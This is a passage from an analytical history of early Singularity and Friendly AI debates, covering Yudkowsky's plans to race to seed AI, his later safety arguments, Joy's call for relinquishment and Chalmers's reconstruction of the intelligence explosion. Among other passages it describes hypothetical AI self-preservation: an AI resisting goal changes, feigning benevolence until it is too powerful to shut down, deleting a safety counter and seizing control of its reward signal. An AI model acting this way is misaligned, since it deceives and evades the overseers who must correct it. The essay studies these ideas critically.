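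The death toll suggests how large a benefit would justify waiting. Fifty-five million deaths a year is a little under 1 percent of a population of six billion. If only people alive now count, a year's delay is worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. If future generations count as well, a much smaller reduction is enough. So the daily deaths support haste only if delay does little or nothing for safety. Bostrom thought the effect of delay on safety would depend on circumstances, such as how far nanotechnology had advanced by then. Yudkowsky thought delay would almost certainly make things worse.

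### Someone will build it anyway

Vinge gave the best-known argument that nobody could stop the Singularity. He wrote that if it can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so attractive that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge's argument is most convincing for advances that bring immediate benefits. A country that gives up better factory robots soon falls behind its rivals. The argument is less convincing for the final step of building a superintelligence, because a government that expected it to kill its citizens would gain nothing by building it first. The argument holds there only if at least one competitor doubts the danger or expects to control it. That is quite likely, but it depends on what people believe,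 which can change.

The argument also has little bearing on timing. A ban that collapsed after twenty years would be a failure in Vinge's sense, although by the Singularitarians' own arithmetic twenty years matters a great deal. Yudkowsky took an even longer view in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), where he described humanity's role as "to become or create our successors" and thought nobody would dispute that something smarter than humans might appear within a few million years. In the *Principles* he expected someone to create it within a thousand years, whatever safeguards were in place. Expecting superintelligence eventually is a reason to think about it at some point, but not to build it by 2010.

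Vinge did not conclude that anyone should hurry. He thought human extinction was possible and might not be the most frightening outcome. He wrote that people were still "the initiators" and could set the starting conditions so that events turned out less badly. He also thought that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs. His argument is a reason to worry about such a race, which the Singularitarians proposed to win.

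### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's own case for hurrying depended mostly on nanotechnology. In March 1999 he wrote that without some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon, "we're dead meat". He feared a war fought with self-copying machines more than an accident with them. *The Plan to Singularity* argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits. He expected powerful organisations to develop military uses of nanotechnology as fast as they could and then use them for blackmail or attack. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the individual steps or guess how governments would react.

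To compare technologies, he estimated when each would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first:

| Technology | Expected year |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Contributions from people whose brains were altered in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

He chose AI because of this table. Extra money and programmers might bring AI forward by ten years, but nobody could bring uploading forward by thirty. His target date was therefore 2010, preferably 2005. He presented it as a deadline for beating nanotechnology, not as the most likely date.

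The dates were guesses. For nanotechnology, he started from the prediction of 2015 that Drexler had given *Wired* magazine in 1995, and chose an earlier date because of recent breakthroughs and investment. He did not explain how he reached his estimate for AI. The case for haste depends on nanotechnology being close as well as dangerous. He gave it a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, but it did not arrive in that period.

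He also thought people should choose between risky actions by estimating how each action changes the probability of each future, and weighing those changes by how good or bad the futures are. In his illustration, one action gives a 50 percent chance of a Singularity and a 30 percent chance of a nanotechnological war, while another gives 45 percent and 20 percent. He didn't say which is better, and the answer depends on the remaining cases, in which neither event has happened yet.

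Suppose a Singularity is worth 1, a war is worth 0, and a world still waiting is worth v. The bolder action is then worth 0.5 + 0.2v and the cautious one 0.45 + 0.35v, so the cautious one is better whenever v is above a third. Yudkowsky thought that a waiting world would eventually end in either a Singularity or a war. If the odds were then the same as under the bolder action, five to three in favor of a Singularity, v would be 0.625 and the cautious action would still be better. The bolder action is better only if the odds worsen during the wait by enough to bring v below a third. He believed that they would worsen as nanotechnology advanced.

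Slowing nanotechnology by ten years would have helped in the race as much as speeding up AI by ten years. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- If democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead.
- Some people feared AI and placed their hopes in nanotechnology, so if each camp tried to suppress the other's technology, both would lose.
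- Politicians who regulated nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI as well.
- Nobody knew enough to choose safely, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

He supported efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, but thought it suicidal to stop developing them. The first reason repeats Vinge's argument and has the same weakness. A ban that rogue states eventually evade could still delay the technology, particularly if most skilled researchers work in countries that enforce the ban.

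### The Plan to Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* was the fullest attempt to turn the argument into a schedule. Yudkowsky had the idea before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw a path from a new programming language to a compiler that could improve itself, and from there to a seed AI. Yudkowsky worked the timeline out backwards from the seed AI. Its main steps, in the order in which programmers would take them, were:

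1. Write Flare, a language that stores programs and data in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach notes to anything. An AI could then record what each part of a program is for.
2. Write Aicore, a free framework for AI that anyone can improve. Developers add a module for each subject, such as cash flow or chess, and the framework supplies general skills such as planning and prediction. The first version should at least match Eurisko.
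3. Build Aicore into Flare, first to help programmers find mistakes and later as part of the language.
4. Connect copies of Aicore around the world, so that a useful trick found by one is available to all.
5. Combine these into a self-optimising compiler, which reads and writes a computer's basic instructions as easily as it does Flare. The AI can now understand and speed up all of its own code.
6. Let the AI connect its own modules and redesign more of itself.
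7. Turn the result into Elisson, the seed AI, by explaining every part of the design to it, including the reasons behind it.
8. Run Elisson on the best supercomputer available.

The early steps were meant to support the later ones. Yudkowsky thought a small group could never write a whole mind, so he wanted to start an industry, as the creators of the World Wide Web had done. AI would begin as a tool that made ordinary software cheaper to write, which would give companies a reason to adopt and improve it. Since the tool worked on programs, every improvement would also be a step towards an AI that could improve itself.

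He hoped for a first public version of Flare within a year. He thought Aicore would need about four years to gain a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else if the project was to finish by 2010. He conceded that this schedule made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

The plan gives the most detail about the most ordinary work. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he described the first version of Aicore as "simply an idea". He expected the sixth step to produce a superbly optimised program that still couldn't do scientific research. In the seventh step, the programmers would add the "fundamental spark of creativity" it needed to go further. He hoped that thousands of experienced AI programmers and the cognitive science of the day would make this possible. He couldn't say how, so most of the schedule leads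 up to the central problem without solving it.

For the short eighth step, renting a supercomputer for a few days might cost a couple of million dollars. He expected Elisson to take over the project once it had passed human ability, and to develop nanotechnology in a couple of days, or at most a couple of weeks, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Tiny machines would then copy themselves quietly around the world until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and human deaths would come to "a screeching halt".

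Yudkowsky noted that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base". His estimate of days leaves little time for chemical reactions and tests, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. By his account, success would also bring nanotechnology into the world within weeks. He wanted a superintelligence to have the technology first and use it well, rather than to prevent it.

### What the money would buy

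Yudkowsky thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. That would pay for one developer on Flare and for himself on Aicore. His rough estimates for larger sums show how far this was from the goal:

| Funding | What he expected it to make possible |
|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
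| About $10 million | Full development teams and professional writers, and as much progress as needed if time were unlimited |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Unrestricted research, and perhaps a seed AI before nanotechnological war |

By these figures, the project would need hundreds or thousands of times its starting budget to have a good chance of meeting its deadline. The first donors would matter mainly because they might attract later ones. Yudkowsky hoped that Silicon Valley's millionaires would adopt the Singularity as their favourite cause, and wrote that the project should not try to save the world "on a shoestring".

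The argument that a few people could influence the outcome grew stronger after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. In a note added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that he now understood seed AI better. He thought a private team might manage without an industry, and he cut the long timeline to three stages of a single program. He kept the old plan in reserve in case seed AI proved harder than he thought. The change came from a new theory, not a working program, so nobody had yet tested how much a small team could do.

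He also prepared for nanotechnology to come first. He proposed designing space stations in advance so that some people could survive a war. He thought the most effective precaution was to design a crude seed AI that would need far more computing power than anyone had, and to run it as soon as nanotechnology provided the hardware. Nanotechnology might therefore have brought AI closer, so comparing the two dates oversimplifies the race.

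He expected many people to dislike the project and thought governments might try to restrict it. He wanted the engineers to keep control of decisions about the final AI. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors who lost their nerve once the seed AI was ready, or insisted on adding unworkable rules to it. He distrusted concentrated power, including his own, and proposed that the institute publish its accounts and let staff leave with the code. These safeguards protected the engineers from interference but gave the rest of humanity no say in the future the engineers would be deciding for them.

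### Why haste looked safe

All this makes sense only if a superintelligence would probably do the right thing without much guidance. In late 1998 Yudkowsky defended that belief on the Extropians list with an argument that he thought he had reduced to "pure logic", as Yudkowsky (1998) put it. Its main steps were:

1. Moral questions have real answers, which are the same for every observer.
2. No human knows for certain what they are.
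3. A superintelligence could find them and would act on them.
4. So people should create one, whatever the answers turn out to be.

Yudkowsky concluded that the decision could be made without considering the possibility that moral questions have no answers, because in that case no choice would be better than any other.

Under this argument, the outcome would be right, but people might not survive it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled having once been sure that the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical and would therefore raise him to their level. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". In December he added that he would defer to a superintelligence's judgement even if he knew that it would lead to human extinction.

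Bostrom rejected the third step because some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and a mind can recognise what is good without wanting to do it. He therefore wanted designers to give a superintelligence strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the designers defined "human" too rigidly, the AI might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He thought the AI should look for correct answers instead of starting with a particular set.

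Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words such as "good" and how they intend to apply them. That weakens the example, because the designers would not have to write down a perfect definition, but they would still have to make the AI care about what the words mean.

The same is true of Yudkowsky's alternative, since a program looks for moral truth only if someone makes it do so. Even then, it might find the truth and not act on it. In another message, Yudkowsky avoided this problem by defining "objective morality" as something real but unknown that roughly matches human goals and motivates superintelligences. Superintelligences would follow such a thing if it existed, but the definition gives no reason to think it does. He told Bostrom that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences weren't bound by morality. He also said he saw no way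 to find out "short of trying it", but nobody could reverse that experiment if it went badly.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky was arguing that people would do better to create an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. He was answering den Otter, a list member who wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become a superintelligence himself. Yudkowsky's reason was that if only one person could succeed, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and no one's chance could be better than one in a hundred.

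This is a good answer to den Otter, but it leaves out the option of taking longer to build a better AI, which matters given Yudkowsky's own numbers. He gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving. He also called how the Powers would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip", and thought a happy outcome was about ten times as likely to come through them as by all other routes together. These figures imply at most about a 55 percent chance that a superintelligence would arrive in time.

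Suppose an extra year of work on the AI's goals lowered that chance from 55 to 50 percent, but raised the chance of good treatment from 50 to 60 percent. The chance of surviving by this route would rise from 27.5 to 30 percent, so the delay would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky ruled this out because he thought the forces involved were far too big for anyone to divert. Programmers could make things worse by adding clumsy rules, but they couldn't make a superintelligence kinder than the truth required. The case for haste depended more on this belief than on optimism about how people would fare.

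This belief was already weakening when Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* in April 2001. He wrote that it was "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but "unknown" whether its ethics would resemble kindness or love. He later gave up the belief altogether.

### A duty to act, and the charge of religion

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that being a Singularitarian required working towards the Singularity, not just expecting it. He gave rough figures for how active a member was: 25 percent for helping when a chance came along, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for planning and creating them.

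Each Singularitarian held this duty personally and would carry on alone if all the others died in an accident. Singularitarians owed one another no obedience or gratitude. A donor who paid for a project was pursuing their own goal, and so was the programmer who took the money. But Singularitarians had to share humanity's fate, so someone who wanted to become a superintelligence and leave everyone else behind was not one of them.

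Yudkowsky was open about the emotional reward. He wrote that because he was trying to end all suffering, he could look any starving or abused person in the eye and felt none of the usual guilt about living in a rich country. This may have kept people working, but it also gave them a reason to want the argument to be true, since someone who believes that one project will solve every problem can ignore everything else with a clear conscience.

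A small group that expects a higher intelligence to end death and suffering invites comparison with a religion. Yudkowsky's answer was that a Singularitarian, by definition, treats the Singularity as a natural event with a technological cause. He compared technology to pressing a button and magic to chanting a spell, and called the Singularity "something really cool that happens when we press a button". People had to make it happen, he wrote, because neither destiny nor moral necessity would. Singularitarians could have religious motives as long as these didn't affect the engineering.

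He also admitted he might be a fanatic, but promised not to be a stupid one. He would keep his sense of humour, and the objection "That's stupid" would take priority over any ideology, including his own. The *Principles* were not articles of faith, and members could reject most of them and still belong.

This answers part of the charge. Whether a program can redesign itself doesn't depend on what people hope. The *Plan* also listed steps and dates, so anyone could check whether the project was succeeding. But people can still protect a belief about technology from evidence, and a rule against stupidity helps only if they notice when they are breaking it.

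One passage in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* seems to confirm that worry. Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication hardly changed as the chances that life has meaning, or that humanity would survive, varied "between 0% and 90%". He considered this a strength, because he could judge arguments calmly when none of them threatened his plans. That is reasonable if every alternative to haste is worse, but not if nanotechnology is far away or if an AI's treatment of people depends on how its programmers design it. Yudkowsky came to accept that it does depend on the design, and he then changed his mind about what to build first.

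## The case for making it safe first, or not building it

In 2001 Yudkowsky still expected a seed AI to become a superintelligence very quickly, but he no longer relied on it to discover and follow the right morality. The expected speed now gave him a reason for care, because if an AI's goals depend on its designers, a fast takeoff may leave them no chance to correct a mistake. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), launched on 15 June, he proposed a design for goals that would stay good for people however much the AI changed itself.

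### Only one chance

Over the next ten years, he and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute developed an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Takeoff may take only weeks or hours.
2. Afterwards the superintelligence would be too powerful for anyone to stop or alter against its will.
3. High intelligence does not by itself give a mind goals that are good for people.
4. A mind that chooses its own modifications will tend to keep the goals it already has.
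5. So its goals have to be right before self-improvement takes off.

The case for haste shares the first two steps. The third step replaces the belief in moral convergence that had made haste look safe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) attributed the danger to indifference, not malice. An AI with almost any goal could use more energy to pursue it, and if it took all the energy available on Earth, people would die. In 2001 Yudkowsky had discussed a similar example, in which an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computers to work on it.

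The institute argued for the fourth step with a story about Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI should likewise reject any change that would make it abandon its current goals. Such resistance protects bad goals as well as good ones, so the starting goals matter a great deal.

The story assumes that the AI can predict what each change will do, and during takeoff it might make a million changes in a row. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. To keep the total risk to 1 percent, the risk from each change could be no more than about one in a hundred million. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for guarantees this strong because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable. Nobody could prove that Deep Blue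 would beat Kasparov, but a programmer could inspect its code and see that it searched for winning positions. This kind of inspection works only if the goal is written in the code where a programmer can read it.

The argument is somewhat weaker if takeoff lasts ten years, since people would then have time to find and fix mistakes, but they could still miss some. The 2010 paper warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise shut it down. Even in a slow takeoff, then, an AI's good behaviour while it is weak isn't reliable evidence of how it will behave once it is powerful.

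Yudkowsky thought designers should plan for a fast takeoff even if they doubted that one would happen. He compared them to the builders of a toll bridge. To be careful about revenue, the builders assume that half as many drivers will come as expected. To be careful about safety, they assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He drew up a similar contrast for AI:

| | Cautious assumption for a forecaster | Cautious assumption for a designer |
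|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and needs human help | Rapid, and directed by the AI |
| Takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Power | The AI needs people's cooperation to survive | The AI has its own nanotechnology |
| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug | The first version can't afford one unrecoverable error |

He admitted that designers can make their assumptions so cautious that the problem becomes impossible to solve. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so he did not consider the two columns equally plausible.

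### Goals that survive self-modification

Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, whatever produced it inside the machine. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because such a method would fail once the AI became intelligent enough. He wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and so he also rejected rules that hold an AI back from what it wants to do, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

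He divided the work into three problems. The problem of content is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, the problem of acquisition is building an AI that can learn what is Friendly, and the problem of structure is building one that wants to learn it. He thought only the problem of structure was unique to Friendly AI. Any very intelligent machine would be good at learning, so it could correct its programmers' mistakes about content as long as it wanted to.

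An AI with an ordinary fixed goal has a motive to resist programmers who try to change it. Once the AI understands itself well enough, it can see that new goals would make it less likely to achieve its present one. Yudkowsky's solution was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its current goals as a best guess about something outside itself, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about that thing. A correction then helps the AI achieve what it is aiming for.

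The AI would learn in stages how far to trust this evidence. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that her keystrokes don't always match her intentions. Later it can learn that her intentions may depend on a mistaken belief, and later still that her moral reasoning may be faulty. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply the same doubt to its own design, so that it could recognise flaws in how its goals worked as well as in the goals themselves.

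He thought this last ability was essential because evidence from the programmers would eventually run out. A superintelligence could predict everything they might say, so it would learn nothing new from hearing it. From then on it would have to act on the reasons behind their statements.

With this design, programmers don't have to write a complete list of good actions, but they still have to make the AI care about what their words are evidence of, not just the words. An AI that only wanted to receive the message "You have been Friendly" could take over the keyboard and type it. Yudkowsky suggested teaching the difference with training examples such as the misspelling, but nobody had an AI that could learn from them.

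He provisionally assumed that a Friendly AI would avoid causing people pain, death or change without their consent, and would try to fulfil their requests. In the most extreme version, which he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space and make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their permission. He thought that people usually objected to such power because humans had evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not share this tendency.

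When people asked what gave him the right to define Friendliness, he replied that the programmers' morality should count for no more than anyone else's once the AI had matured. He added that at least 95 percent of people would agree that an AI shouldn't exterminate humanity, so the programmers had at least one definite goal. This is a good answer to the objection that "Friendly" means nothing, but it doesn't settle whether people want a Sysop.

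### Safeguards before they seem necessary

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to add these features well before an AI seemed to need them. He noted that a takeoff becomes possible when an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither condition depends on how much of the goal system the programmers have finished, so a project could reach that point with its safety work unfinished.

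Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, which he compared with the first atomic test. Before that test, physicists took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to calculate it, and one estimate put the chance at three in a million. As far as he knew, nobody had asked the equivalent question about Eurisko before Lenat switched it on, and the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff turned out to be impossible.

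He proposed a simple precaution for any program that improves itself, an "improvements counter". Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day:

- After 50,000 improvements that no programmer has checked, it stops improving itself and calls the programmers.
- If the count still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down.
- The program checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could go a long way in an hour.

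Programmers could add the counter to a primitive AI without solving any research problem. But it counts improvements without measuring their size, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. If each improvement added 0.001 percent to the AI's ability, 50,000 of them would make it about 65 percent more capable. If each added 0.01 percent, the AI would be almost 150 times as capable before the counter stopped it. A more advanced AI might also delete the counter as a bug, so he thought the AI would eventually have to understand and agree with the reason for pausing.

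He recommended that the Singularity Institute keep its safety features two or more steps ahead of what its AI needed. He thought a company that seriously expected its AI to pass human intelligence should stay one step ahead on structure and supply the 10 percent of the content that would provide 90 percent of the benefit. He accepted this lower standard because companies had less freedom to spend time on safety, although their AIs would be no less dangerous.

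### Safety without delay

By the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what to build, but he still thought that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He saw no point in leaving the problem to a later generation, which would face the same options after many people then alive had died of old age.

*Creating Friendly AI* gave two further reasons not to wait. First, Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would fall only slightly behind a careless one. Second, faster computers make it easier to build an AI but no easier to make it Friendly. With enough computing power, a mediocre team could build an AI without understanding it, and someone might even create one by accident.

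The first reason was a guess based on a theory nobody had put into practice. If Friendliness takes as long as everything else, careful projects fall behind. Faster computers don't solve the problem, which was the second reason, but people can keep working on the theory in the meantime, and Yudkowsky expected to improve it "with time and experience". Delay would therefore help if the theory advanced quickly enough to outweigh the growing danger from careless projects.

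He did recognise that competition could defeat his plan. If computing power became so plentiful that careless methods worked best, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. If each project had a 5 percent chance of cutting corners, the chance that none did would be about 60 percent with ten projects and less than 1 percent with a hundred.

### Joy's case for giving it up

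Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted much of the forecast and concluded that people should not build such machines at all. He had considered intelligent robots science fiction until the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. He first made his case in a short talk in October 1999, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). *Wired* published the expanded version, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in April 2000.

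Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so that a single machine or organism could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would let a small group or even one person cause mass destruction. Companies were developing these technologies for profit and had no incentive to publicise the dangers.

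Joy's argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level robots by 2030, and thought it a small step from one such robot to a species that makes improved copies of itself. Moravec had compared the outcome to the fate of South America's marsupials, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, which left him doubtful that designers could control what followed.

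Joy considered two ways to live with these technologies and rejected both. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, but Joy feared it could attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack its own body. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. He thought the only realistic choice left was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

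Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that the weapons would take great effort to develop but would then be easy to copy, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. An international ban followed in 1972. Joy wanted similar treaties for the new technologies, with inspections and an oath for scientists, who would have to report violations even if doing so harmed them. He conceded that inspections would be much harder than for nuclear weapons, because the same research served commercial and military purposes. He also accepted that companies and individuals would have to give up some secrecy.

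Transhumanists replied quickly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the Extropy Institute's website in May 2000, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. Yudkowsky replied in more detail in *Creating Friendly AI*. He objected to Joy's use of "we", because humanity doesn't make decisions as a group. If it could agree to give up AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. He argued that if most countries banned AI, computers would still get faster, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". The ban would also stop open research on Friendly AI, so whoever built the first AI would know less about making it safe.

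He thought relinquishment appealed to people because they recoil from any risk of extinction instead of looking for the smallest one. In his illustration, one policy has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of leading to a 90 percent risk of extinction. Another carries a definite 20 percent risk of extinction. The first policy sounds better to someone who can't accept any risk, but its total risk of extinction is 85.5 percent.

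He chose numbers that illustrate the point clearly, but they don't show that a ban resembles the first policy. Elsewhere he said, more fairly, that giving up a technology makes sense only if a delay of a few years is worth having a country or group that broke the ban develop it first. That depends on how long the delay lasts and how much more dangerous the rule-breaker is.

Joy's precedent supports both sides. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which is the kind of cheating Yudkowsky predicted. Yet the United States kept to its decision and didn't suffer a Soviet biological attack. The precedent is less reassuring for AI if the first superintelligence settles the outcome, because a single violation could then defeat the agreement. But the most advanced AI now needs huge data centres, which are far easier to find than a hacker's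 basement.

The institute later softened its reply. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote only that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce".

### "I'm not ready"

In late 2002 Yudkowsky realised that building a Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had supposed. He described this change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008, including "My Best and Worst Mistake" and "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" (LessWrong, 2008). In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled seeing that for six years he had avoided changing his plans to fit what he had learned, and that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

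He also wrote that a person could argue that something was the best course of action, and that nature was "still allowed to say 'So what?'" and kill them. His 2001 standard was different. *Creating Friendly AI* had required only that the remaining risk from a Friendly AI be small compared with that of a nanotechnological war or another catastrophe. By that test, a frightening enough alternative could justify a very dangerous project. The comparison wasn't wrong in itself, because people still have to choose between risks, but it had led him to ask whether his plan was better than the alternatives without asking often enough whether it would work.

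He also considered other routes, writing in a December 2002 message that he would like research organisations to try to raise human intelligence, and would give them his ideas if someone provided at least $100 million a year. He thought humanity wasn't attentive enough to fund this, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

Yudkowsky's fullest later statement of the danger is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published in 2008. The draft of 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". The warning applies to his own earlier work as well as to other people's.

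The chapter distinguishes two ways to fail. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't do what its programmers intended. If they train it to value smiling human faces, for example, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build exactly what they intended, and it turns out to be bad for people. Better engineering prevents only the first kind. The chapter also explains why a long period of slow progress might not give much warning. Its example is the first nuclear reactor, which was barely past the threshold for a growing chain reaction. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 more, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes.

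Yudkowsky has dismissed everything he wrote up to 2002, including *Creating Friendly AI* and the plans for moving quickly. He also says on his website that he no longer considers the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* useful for building an AI. He still accepts the idea of an intelligence explosion, and still thinks that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of intelligent life from Earth.

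He also told the science journalist Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he no longer thought Moore's law could predict when AI would arrive, and that he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many meanings. He still thought the threshold that mattered was the point at which AI software could strongly improve itself, but nobody knew whether it was near or far. He now said that outcomes were "not good by default". The urgent task was now to solve the safety problem before AI reached that threshold, rather than to build the machine before a deadline.

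### Designing for machines that do not exist

On the gradualist view, engineers will see what goes wrong with early AIs and correct it as they build better ones. Anyone who works on safety decades in advance has to guess how the machines will work, and may solve the wrong problem. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a similar objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, though it didn't depend on a slow takeoff. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things.

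Yudkowsky answered that building AGI and making it safe were not separate problems. He saw Friendly AI research as AGI research that ruled out the many designs whose goals would be unstable. He wrote that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He had already worked out a few basic problems that he thought looked fatal, and other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

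In its 2010 paper, the institute gave a more modest answer. It granted that the risks would become easier to reduce as advanced AI came closer. But nobody could rule out an early arrival, and an intelligence explosion might leave too little time for safety work that began late. The institute therefore favoured research whose benefits would build up and didn't depend on one AI design, such as the mathematics of programs that rewrite themselves without changing their goals, and ways to prevent an arms race.

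*Creating Friendly AI* provides some evidence for both sides. Much of its design assumes an AI that can read and revise an explicit system of goals. Yudkowsky listed neural networks that can't inspect themselves among the easier cases, because such an AI couldn't rewrite its own goals. Engineers now build the most capable AIs from neural networks whose goals nobody wrote down, so most of that design doesn't fit them. But researchers now test those networks for one of the problems he started from, an AI's resistance to having its goals changed.

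The value of early work also depends on whether lessons from weak AIs apply to strong ones. Yudkowsky told Horgan that his institute's efforts would be unnecessary if the methods experts develop for controlling AIs below human level also worked well above it, if there were no intelligence explosion, or if every sufficiently advanced AI turned out to be nice.

Legg also objected that a small group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future, because he expected Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in finishing a harmful AI sooner. That is a good reason not to join the race, but others could still win it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist", who would sign other projects' secrecy agreements and help them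 with their safety work. If Legg was right about the timing, a careful group could make a difference only by persuading faster projects to use its results or wait for them.

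## Whether each improvement pays for the next

Those who argued for haste and those who argued for caution both expected a fast takeoff. That can happen only if each improvement in an AI makes the next one easy enough to find, and Good gave no argument that it would. Philosophers have since identified what he left unproved, and economists have expressed much of that as a number that researchers can try to measure.

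### Good's argument, step by step

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which step fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
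2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers assumed at each step that there would be no obstacle such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. He also allowed far more time than people on the mailing lists had. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the third step.

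The second step depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argued that they would probably use a method they could extend. Not every method qualifies. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Similarly, a more exact copy of a human brain is no more intelligent than a rough one that works. Programming and machine learning can be extended, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or train it further. Companies now build AI by machine learning and have extended the method many times, which supports this step.

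The third step is Good's, and it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine 10 percent more intelligent than the best its designer could design. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because at 10 percent a generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. That is seven weeks if a generation takes a day and about 25 years if it takes six months.

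Chalmers thought diminishing returns, such as gains that halve with each generation, were perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. He doubted they would occur, because small differences in people's ability seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

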